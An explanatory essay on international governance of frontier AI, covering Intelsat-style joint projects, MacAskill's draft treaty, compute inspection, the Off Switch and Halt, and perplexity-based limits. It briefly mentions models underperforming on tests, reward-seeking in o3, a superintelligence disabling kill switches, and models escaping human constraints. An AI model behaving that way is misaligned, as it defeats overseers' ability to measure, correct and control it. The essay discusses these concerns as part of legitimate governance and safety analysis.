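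Bostrom also thought an international project might need to isolate itself almost completely. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, replied that such secrecy makes less sense if building AI is "a long and incremental slog". So far Brundage looks closer to the truth, since companies have improved their models in many small steps while selling them to the public. Recursive improvement could still make the last steps much faster.

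Rivals can also cooperate on safety without building anything together. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to detect nuclear explosions while still competing in nuclear weapons.

### Three institutions to copy

Most designs for a joint project draw on one of three precedents. CERN is the European laboratory for particle physics. The Baruch Plan was a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Intelsat was an international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system.

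| | CERN | Baruch Plan | Intelsat on its 1964 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | European states at first | All countries, through the United Nations | The United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia, with others joining later |
| **Funding** | Contributions scaled to national income | Never settled, because the plan failed | Members invested capital, paid for use and received returns |
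| **Voting** | One vote per member state | No veto for a state facing punishment | In proportion to use, so the United States began with 60.1% |
| **Control of the product** | Scientists publish the results | An international authority would own or manage all dangerous facilities | Joint ownership of the satellites, with members free to use the inventions |

CERN exists because particle accelerators cost too much for most countries to build alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that AI infrastructure is becoming similarly expensive. However, it dismisses a joint project between the United States and China as "neither feasible nor desurable", and presents the F-35 fighter programme as a better model than CERN. The United States led that programme, and its allies helped pay for an aircraft they would then buy. Copying CERN would also be a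 problem because physicists can safely publish a particle measurement, but a laboratory that published its method for building superintelligence would give it to every rival and thief.

The Baruch Plan grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the US government earlier in 1946. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) notes that the report's authors unanimously rejected a system that relied on inspectors. They expected endless disputes about which nuclear work was peaceful, and wanted an international body to control the materials, including the uranium and thorium mines, so that any national attempt to build a bomb would be obvious. When Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, he added that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs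 only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first and would not give up its veto, so the plan failed.

Intelsat did get built, under voting rules that gave the United States control without making its allies powerless. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar, explains how these rules worked. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the requirement for some decisions, such as budgets and launches, fell to 8.5%. Those three countries could supply that without the Europeans, who could therefore delay these decisions but not block them.

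The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The terms that replaced them in 1973 capped the American share at 40% and began to move management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. Intelsat had covered the globe by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

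Forethought describes this model as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a science project. That description fits what AI companies sell now better than it fits superintelligence, which could have far more military value than communications satellites did. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that this military value makes sharing harder. But the United States needs its allies more than it did in 1964, because Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

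### An "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill turned the model into a plan, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. He defines AGI much more demandingly than usual, as a system that does essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than human experts. The project would then build superintelligence.

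MacAskill's proposed joint project would begin with a few democracies forming a coalition to bargain with the United States. Once the two sides had a deal, they would invite all other countries to join. Very large companies could also join later. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, and leaves China out because he assumes the United States would refuse to have it as a founder.

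The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would bring AGI sooner, even though the proposal is meant to improve safety. MacAskill accepts the earlier arrival because a developer far ahead of everyone else could stop when it needed to.

Votes would depend on equity, the share of the project that each member owns:

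| Owner | Share of the equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Later members | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Apparently none for non-members |

The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine.

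The draft treaty leaves out the second condition. Without it, if only the founders had bought voting shares so far, the United States would have 52 of the 67 percentage points that carry votes, or 78%, and could make even the major decisions alone. It would keep that power until other countries held more than 26 points between them. The other founders would have 15, so later members would have to buy more than 11, and shares bought by companies would not count. The rule about founders is therefore the main limit on American power, and anyone negotiating such a treaty should insist on it.

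MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

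Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they did not train frontier models without permission and did not attack members. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share the 10% of equity, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, each would get about 0.026% from the equal half. India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would get about 0.9% more from the other half. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

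The project would work under limits too. It could not make its AI loyal to one country or person, or build models that could help terrorists cause a catastrophe. Its models would have to be impossible for even a state's hackers to steal, which RAND considers out of reach at present. Members would need the project's permission to train models outside it with more than 10²⁷ calculations, and would have to show that the models were not learning to automate AI research. That threshold is ten times the one in the American reporting rule of 2023. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests restricting only the most dangerous abilities, above all automated AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. This would leave companies more to sell and less reason to oppose the project, but MacAskill is not sure that developers can separate the abilities.

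### Is such a project worth having?

MacAskill compares it with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Reasons to prefer the international project | Reasons to prefer the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| US government project | Less risk of an AI-backed dictatorship, more legitimacy, more sharing of benefits, perhaps a larger lead | Less bureaucracy, fewer people who could leak secrets |
| Private companies under regulation | Less racing, more time for safety, better security | Power less concentrated, more innovation |
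| Project led by the United Nations | Easier to achieve, fewer concessions to authoritarian states, no deadlock in the Security Council | More legitimacy, China more likely to take part |

He tentatively considers the international project the best feasible option. His main doubts are that it would be a very unusual form of governance, that its decisions might be poor and slow, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies do.

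He thinks most of the benefit comes from a monopoly on AGI, at least for a while, and from a check on the leading country's slide into dictatorship. The monopoly matters most for safety, because without it the project would be just one more competitor.

The worry about slow decisions is easier to answer. One member of the Bostrom reading group pointed out that the best software tends to come from small teams who know each other well, and expected an international collaboration to run late and over budget. MacAskill's project would leave the engineering to a company and give foreign governments a say over only a few questions. Delays would then come at the major decisions, where they may be worthwhile.

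The United States' reasons for agreeing are less obvious. Collaboration would let it share the cost, attract foreign researchers and get priority access to the best chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project. MacAskill admits that such threats look unlikely today but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close. The threat to withhold machines could also weaken over time, since the United States would no longer need new chips once it had enough to build AGI.

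### When the project becomes the government

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) explains how the first AGI project could end up governing the world without anyone voting for it. Somebody has to decide what the AI should value and whom it should obey, and the obvious candidate is the project's board, whose original job was to manage a technology programme. If AGI then improves itself very quickly, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. The board would then be making decisions for everyone.

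They don't think this is certain, because progress might be slow enough for others to catch up, or outsiders might force the project to share its weights. But an international project is harder to resist than a national one, because it has more armies behind it and may control the whole chip industry. Including several countries guards against abuse by one of them, but it also makes the project as a whole more powerful.

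Even so, MacAskill and Hadshar prefer several governments to one, and they use a deliberately simple model to explain why. If a democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat, a project under one leader faces a 20% risk. If four leaders would have to conspire, the risk falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, but authoritarian movements often spread from country to country. The "Intelsat for AGI" also has this protection only for major decisions, because one leader can make every other decision alone.

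The same reasoning leads them to favour a coalition of democracies over a worldwide body. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%. They also argue that replacing one ruler with a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while including the rest of humanity multiplies it by only another ten or so. People outside the coalition may not find this persuasive. MacAskill's nine founders have roughly 9% of the world's population, and he concedes that the arrangement would be unjust to most of the others.

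Votes would need fixed weights, because AI might let a country expand its population very quickly and outvote the rest. The first arrangement should be temporary, since people would design a better one with AGI to advise them. MacAskill's draft requires new terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's members did renegotiate on schedule, but the United States had less to lose then. A country that controlled a superintelligence could refuse to renegotiate, and the other founders would have to rely on kill switches that the superintelligence might already have learned to disable.

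### A coalition without China

A project that excludes China is collaborative among its members but may still be racing against China. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States and friendly countries would pool their money to get decisively ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that such an effort would give China a reason to attack. Inviting China to join as a minority shareholder might not change that, since its main rival, the United States, would hold 52%.

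MacAskill replies that China would have something to lose. If it stayed in good standing, it would receive cheap AI, income from its equity and a promise about its sovereignty. If it raced, it would lose AI-related trade. This is probably a better offer than a purely American project would make. Whether it is good enough depends mostly on the promise. Chinese leaders would have to believe that a coalition able to disarm them would choose not to, and China would not control any of the plan's kill switches.

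The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a competing satellite network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small and did Intelsat no harm, but even a small rival AI project could lose control of what it built. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledged in their study of Intelsat that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, and suggested a second tier of members with limited access to the technology. A second tier would make it easier for China to join, but China would find it harder to trust the parts of the project it could not see.

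### One project or several?

In a comment on MacAskill and Hadshar's essay, Ebenezer Dukakis objected that a single project is a single point of failure. Political movements cross borders, so the same faction might win power in several member countries and then control the project. Dukakis would rather design institutions that could survive many failures at once, especially failures with a common cause.

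This argument works for political capture, because if one of five projects falls to a would-be dictator, the other four can resist. It doesn't work for loss of control if a single runaway superintelligence could ruin everyone, because each extra project adds another chance of disaster. If each of the five had an independent 15% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 56%. The choice between one project and several therefore depends on whether people worry more about political capture or loss of control.

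A compromise suggested in the Bostrom reading group would have one team build the system while outside teams study it for flaws. Any team that found a mistake would win the right to correct it. The outside teams could catch errors the builders missed, but they would offer less protection against a corrupt board, which could dismiss them.

### Would agreement come in time?

Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for how quickly countries can agree to collaborate. In August 1962, the United States passed the law that started the process, with hardly any plan for how other countries would take part, and it signed the agreement two years later. It had few partners to negotiate with, the Europeans bargained as a bloc, and everyone postponed the hardest questions.

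At the same pace, talks that began in January 2027 would finish in early 2029. The AI Futures Project's forecasters said in their November 2026 update that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Even if that forecast is several years too early, a joint project would have little time to hire staff and build data centres. Governments are also most likely to agree once they expect AI to improve explosively, and that may be when they have the least time left. MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, in which case the main attraction of a joint project would be sharing costs.

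One of Forethought's companion proposals is meant to gain time. Once AI crossed an agreed threshold of ability, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very short compared with the time it took to negotiate Intelsat, so the drafts would have to exist already. This is a good reason to work out the details now, even for people who doubt that any government will adopt them soon.

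States could also halt development first and start a joint project afterwards. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a single global project as a condition for ending a halt. Developers would no longer be rushing and could spend more on safety research. But states would first have to agree to the halt, and the project would then need perhaps unprecedented coordination. The project might also become powerful compared with any single member.

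Bostrom (2025) has since made a less ambitious proposal in *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, which would let people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Foreign shareholders would gain profits and votes under ordinary company law, without a new treaty organisation. He doubts that an international body could move fast enough or keep its secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries.

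Bostrom calculates that a purely American project would spread ownership even less equally than the world's shares are spread now. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, ownership of the world's shares scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project in which Americans had equal stakes and everyone else had none would score about 0.96. These scores measure how widely the benefits would spread, which has little bearing on whether countries would race. A Chinese fund could own part of an American company while China built its own system, and Bostrom accepts that shares alone would not stop rivals from racing. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* describes the model as a temporary way to keep development relatively safe while people work out something better.

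### A club, a set of limits or a monopoly

States could also cooperate without a joint project. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare an international monopoly with two other regimes that might restrain governments as well as companies.

| Regime | What it requires | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation with rules on use | A few powers keep the technology, control its export and compensate the rest | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Members of the club can still race |
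| Verified limits | Every power accepts caps on development and lets others check them | None that bound major powers on a comparable technology | Intrusive checks that could miss cheating |
| International monopoly | One body controls an essential input, such as advanced chips | The Acheson–Lilienthal proposal, which failed | Someone could capture the body, or it could seize power |

They consider non-proliferation the most feasible option because it lets the strongest states keep their advantage. It is also easier to monitor, since tracking goods across a border is less intrusive than checking how a country uses them at home. Non-proliferation would work best if the danger levelled off, as it did with nuclear weapons. Once each superpower could survive a nuclear attack and strike back, a few more warheads gained it little. If a slightly better AI always brings a large advantage, the states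 that already have the technology will keep cutting corners on safety. An agreement between the United States and China would keep dangerous AI from many other countries, but it would not stop the race between the two of them, which is the most important one.

Verified limits would address that race directly, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers accepting them for a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The 1972 ban on biological weapons is not a clear case because the major powers that signed it already had a better substitute in nuclear weapons, the treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union broke it. Limits could even make a race more dangerous by keeping competitors close together.

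A monopoly needs less intrusive checks, because inspectors would only have to work out whether anyone outside the project had enough chips to attempt a training run, not whether a particular run was allowed. A very large lead might discourage competitors without any inspection. But states would have to trust the monopoly with part of their own security. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest giving each of several powers a digital key, so that no training run could start without all the keys, or building the data centres where any major power could destroy them. The second idea resembles the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, except that everyone would have agreed in advance to be vulnerable.

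Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say which regime would work best. MacAskill's plan combines all three: a monopoly for the most advanced systems, limits on training elsewhere, and rewards for countries that stay out. It therefore needs control over chips, reliable checks and enough generosity to keep non-members content. The project would also have to keep lowering the training limits as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then three years from now a run of 10²⁷ calculations will achieve what would take 27 times as many today. Each time the project lowered the limits, it would be asking other countries to give up work they had been free to do the year before.

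## How could rivals check that agreed limits are kept?

A limit on training compute is easier to check than most others, because a leading model takes many thousands of chips to train and inspectors can count chips. But the check would weaken every year as developers learned to get the same results with less hardware. Limits on what a model can do would last longer, but inspectors would need access to the model, which China is unlikely to give them. In late 2026, companies and governments proposed several sets of common rules without agreeing on who would check them.

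Agreed limits are a looser form of collaboration than a joint project. Each company or state keeps its own laboratory but accepts the same limits, or the same halt, as its rivals. In the trust dilemma that Roussel and colleagues describe, a state will pause only if it expects its rival to pause too, and it has little reason to expect that without some way of checking.

### What inspectors could see

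| What the agreement limits | What a verifier could observe | How a cheat could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip deliveries, buildings, power use, records of how long the chips ran | Hide chips, split the work between sites, use better algorithms |
| Capability | How the finished model does on tests | Train the model to do badly on the tests, or present a weaker one |
| Deployment | What customers can buy or download | Use the model only inside the company or the army |
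| Automated research | Records of what AI agents did and how much compute they used | Describe the research as product testing |

Deployment is the easiest of these to observe, since a company can't secretly sell a model to millions of people. But a ban on sales wouldn't stop recursive improvement. A limit on automated research would address that danger directly, but inspectors would find it very hard to enforce. An AI agent fixing a bug in a payment page looks much like one fixing a bug in a training program, unless someone reads the code.

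Capability tests come only after the developer has trained the model. Compute is the one thing inspectors could measure during training, and they could do much of that work without seeing the model weights.

### A check on compute, step by step

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model, the threshold in MacAskill's plan. If a typical chip does 500 trillion useful calculations a second, a training run at that limit would take about 23 million chip-days. A developer with 231,000 chips could finish it in 100 days.

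The inspectors would start by locating the chips. Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, so inspectors could use the factories' delivery records to trace each batch to its buyer, then visit the data centre to compare serial numbers. They would also need access to factories in China, which makes some chips. Chips that changed hands before the agreement would be harder to trace, but 231,000 of them in one place would be hard to hide because they would draw 300 megawatts (1.3 kilowatts each, including cooling), about as much as 250,000 American homes.

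The operators would then account for how they used the chips. A site with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days available in a 30-day month. If its records cover only 2.4 million, the missing 600,000 would be enough for 2.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is under 3% of the limit, and the chips may have been idle. But the gap could also be one site's share of a large run spread over many sites, so the inspectors would have to add up the gaps across the country.

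If the gaps looked suspicious, inspectors would visit. They could compare the operator's records with the electricity meter and repeat a random sample of the recorded work to check that the results match. They could also inspect the cabling, because chips that train one model together exchange far more data than chips that answer separate customers. Barnett and Scher still list as an open question how governments could monitor even known compute closely enough to be sure that nobody is using it to break a halt.

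The other governments would then have to respond before the run finished. Suppose operators report monthly, an inspection takes two weeks, and governments spend a month deciding what to do. A 100-day run that began just after a report could be 74 days old by the time they decided, leaving 26 days to stop it. If the cheat used a million chips, the run would take only 23 days and could be over before the first report was due. Monthly reports would be too slow for the largest sites, which would need continuous monitoring.

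The possible penalties also work at different speeds. Refusing to deliver more chips would hurt a state's next training run more than its current one. Trade sanctions take months to have much effect. Sabotage would be fast enough, but it could start the kind of conflict the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Why a fixed limit loosens

If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁷ calculations allows more capability every year, and a secret project needs fewer chips:

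| Years after the agreement | What 10²⁷ calculations achieve, in calculations at the original efficiency | Chips needed to match the original limit's capability in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 231,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 77,000 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁷ | 26,000 |
| 3 | 27 × 10²⁷ | 8,600 |
| 5 | 243 × 10²⁷ | 950 |

After two years, a country with 2.6 million chips would need to hide only 1% of them to secretly train what had once been the most capable model allowed. After five years, the hidden site would use little more than a megawatt of power, which an ordinary factory could disguise.

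This matters less than it seems if the limit stays fixed, since everyone else could by then openly train something much stronger. It matters a great deal under a halt, or if the parties keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady, which would mean cutting it by two thirds each year, to about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations after five years. Far more organisations could exceed a limit that low, and inspectors would have to watch all of them.

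The parties could also try to slow the improvement in algorithms. A secret site can use better methods only if its staff invent, read about or steal them, and a halt on frontier research would probably leave fewer to find. But such a halt would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, because a good idea may need only a few people and some small experiments.

### The Off Switch

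Barnett and Scher want states to build the capacity to halt AI development before deciding whether to use it. This "Off Switch", as they call it, is the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI work and stop it on demand. Governments might register their chips, train inspectors, agree on who may order a shutdown, and pass laws that let officials close a data centre. Companies could keep working in the meantime.

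A "Halt" would be the decision to use it. Barnett and Scher define this as a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until researchers have good reason to believe that work can resume without risking catastrophe. They think this could take decades.

They argue that even people who doubt that a halt will ever be necessary should want the option. The systems needed for a halt would also help governments keep dangerous AI from terrorists, for example. But these systems would take a long time to build, and if governments waited until an emergency to start looking for the world's chips, they would probably find them too late.

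A government with the power to stop dangerous AI could also stop harmless AI. It could cripple a foreign competitor or shut down services its opponents relied on, and the states in charge could exempt their own laboratories. Even Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a bad lock-in under their plan as medium.

Requiring several states to agree to each order would make abuse harder but also protect states that cheat. If four out of five powers had to agree, any two could block action against either of them. A time limit might work better. An emergency order could take effect quickly and lapse after 60 days unless a larger majority renewed it, so governments would have to keep justifying it.

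A halt would also delay whatever good AI might do, which Barnett and Scher count among its drawbacks. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would otherwise produce treatments that saved a million lives a year. A ten-year halt would then mean 10 million more deaths. But if the halt lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people alive. On these figures a halt would be worthwhile for up to 80 years, though someone who thought it would barely reduce the risk could reasonably reject even a short one. The objection is weaker against the Off Switch, which delays nothing until somebody uses it.

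### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before it passed each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

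That is a little harsh, because OpenAI had at least suggested something to measure. The measure comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment.

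Suppose the next two words of a passage are "boiling water", and the model gives "boiling" a probability of 1/2 and then "water" a probability of 1/8. The probability of both is 1/16. With two words, the perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 here.

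OpenAI measures its loss mostly on its own private code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the results, to which the table adds the perplexity:

| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

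The differences look tiny for such large changes in ability, so it is hard to decide where to set a limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI might be right about what happens near 0.7, but a cautious agreement would have to set its limit well before anyone could test that prediction.

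Perplexity has one advantage over compute, which is that it measures the result of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A company therefore can't get round a perplexity limit by making pretraining more efficient. A member of METR's staff, speaking personally, thought this made perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency.

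### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

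A limit on pretraining loss would miss many gains in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Don't Worry About the Vase likewise found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 might therefore have allowed OpenAI to build GPT-5.2.

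Kaplan also warned that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The reward-seeking found in OpenAI's o3 somewhat supports this worry. A company could also use its time under a limit to find better training methods, then improve very quickly once the limit rose.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. If the same holds for the leading companies' closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably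 slow progress by less, because companies that could no longer compete on pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

Companies could also cheat on the score itself. Ivanov imagines a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it was otherwise. An inspector would notice such a crude trick, but there may be subtler ones.

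Kaplan also objects that each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the figures. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) adds that neither of OpenAI's essays included outside checks, whereas Kaplan suggested evaluators who work inside the companies. An outside body could make the figures comparable by testing every model on the same secret text. It would have to measure loss per character, because models divide words into fragments differently.

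A company could still give the testers a weaker model than its best one, but records of compute would help to catch this. If a company had used 10²⁷ calculations over the year and the model it presented accounted for only a tenth of them, inspectors would know to ask about the rest. They could count reinforcement learning in the same total, which would deal with much of Kaplan's main objection. Neither tests nor compute records are adequate alone, but a company would find it considerably harder to cheat on both.

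### Paris, Manchester and the United Nations

Governments made three broader proposals in November 2026:

| | Paris Call | Manchester Compact | UN call |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 9 November | 30 November, for the G20 in 2027 | 23 November |
| **Who backs it** | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch government's list | Britain, which proposed it | Secretary-General António Guterres |
| **What it asks for** | Disclosure, outside tests "where appropriate", ways to shut models down, incident reports | Human oversight, disclosure, independent checks, beneficial use | A global framework within a year, with independent oversight |
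| **What it binds anyone to** | Political promises, with no penalties | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| **What it leaves unverified** | Whether companies report everything and whether the shutdown mechanisms work | How independent checkers would get access | Who would do the overseeing, and with what powers |

The Paris Call is the only one of the three that companies have signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Britain, Canada, France, Japan and five other states, and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a Turkish report based on a Canadian government statement, lists six states, ten companies and four civil-society groups, and says that others could still sign. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

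The developers' most specific promise is to have mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training or internal use. Of these proposals, this comes closest to Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, but only the company itself could shut down its models. Developers also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but did not settle who decides when it is appropriate. Signatories committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a company whose government has set none has little to comply with. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks effective enforcement.

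When the Paris meeting ended, Britain was already planning to take international AI standards to the 2027 G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Three weeks later, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The G20 is more useful than the Paris meeting in one respect, because the United States and China are both members. But both would have to accept the text, so the parts about independent checks may be dropped.

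Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). That order is risky because Britain would be asking other countries to open their companies to inspection before it had passed a law requiring the same of its own.

The one-year deadline is the most ambitious part of UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for independent AI oversight, which Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Guterres has no power to impose that oversight. Chatham House, a British research institute on international affairs, doubts that UN bodies could enforce rules against powerful states or keep up with the technology. It also warns that because the UN usually decides by consensus, its agreements tend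 to go no further than the least willing member will accept.

### Why Washington and Beijing resist

According to Chatham House, the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home if it wants to, so it sees nothing to gain from an international agreement that constrains them. Chatham House also says China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods.

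China's objection applies less to checks on compute than to tests of capability, because inspectors can count chips and read meters without copying a model. But a complete list of data centres would show an attacker what to target, so a government that feared sabotage would hesitate to give it to a rival. It might prefer to give the list to a neutral body that reported only whether the totals added up.

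The American objection is harder to answer, because any equal limit restricts the leader more. If the United States could train with 10²⁸ calculations and China with 10²⁷, a limit of 10²⁷ would remove the whole American advantage in compute without reducing what China could do. Washington would probably accept such a limit only if it feared losing control of AI more than it valued its lead.

Inspectors would also need money and expertise. When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. If governments could not hire enough specialists, they would have to rely on the companies to explain their own records.

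Attitudes have shifted somewhat in both capitals. The White House had preferred to leave companies alone, but in its September Accord it got them to promise to use outside auditors. In early November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). The Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, then published an essay on the risks. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), a LessWrong post, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative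 Chinese publication.

These steps suggest that both governments are increasingly willing to demand checks from their own companies, though none of the steps lets a foreign inspector into a data centre. Domestic checks would give both governments inspectors and records to build on if they later agreed to check each other. Chatham House thinks a lasting international system may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating.

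## How do the routes compare in risk?

No route is safest on every count. In the broadest published comparison, a national race carries the highest risk of war and lasting concentration of power, while development by lightly regulated companies carries the highest risk of misuse. International restraint does best on nearly every count, but it has to last long enough to be useful. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how hard alignment is and how likely an agreement is to collapse, and nobody knows either.

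### Four scenarios and four risks

Barnett and Scher rated four scenarios, each of which resembles one of the routes to some degree. They use "misuse" to mean that someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe, deliberately or carelessly, for example with a biological weapon. "War" means a conflict between great powers, and "bad lock-in" means a lasting bad outcome, such as a global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in | Closest route |
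|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid | Unplanned emergence, or companies that aim at superintelligence |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High | Military |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid | Military rivalry that stops short of superintelligence |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid | Collaborative, but with nothing built at first |

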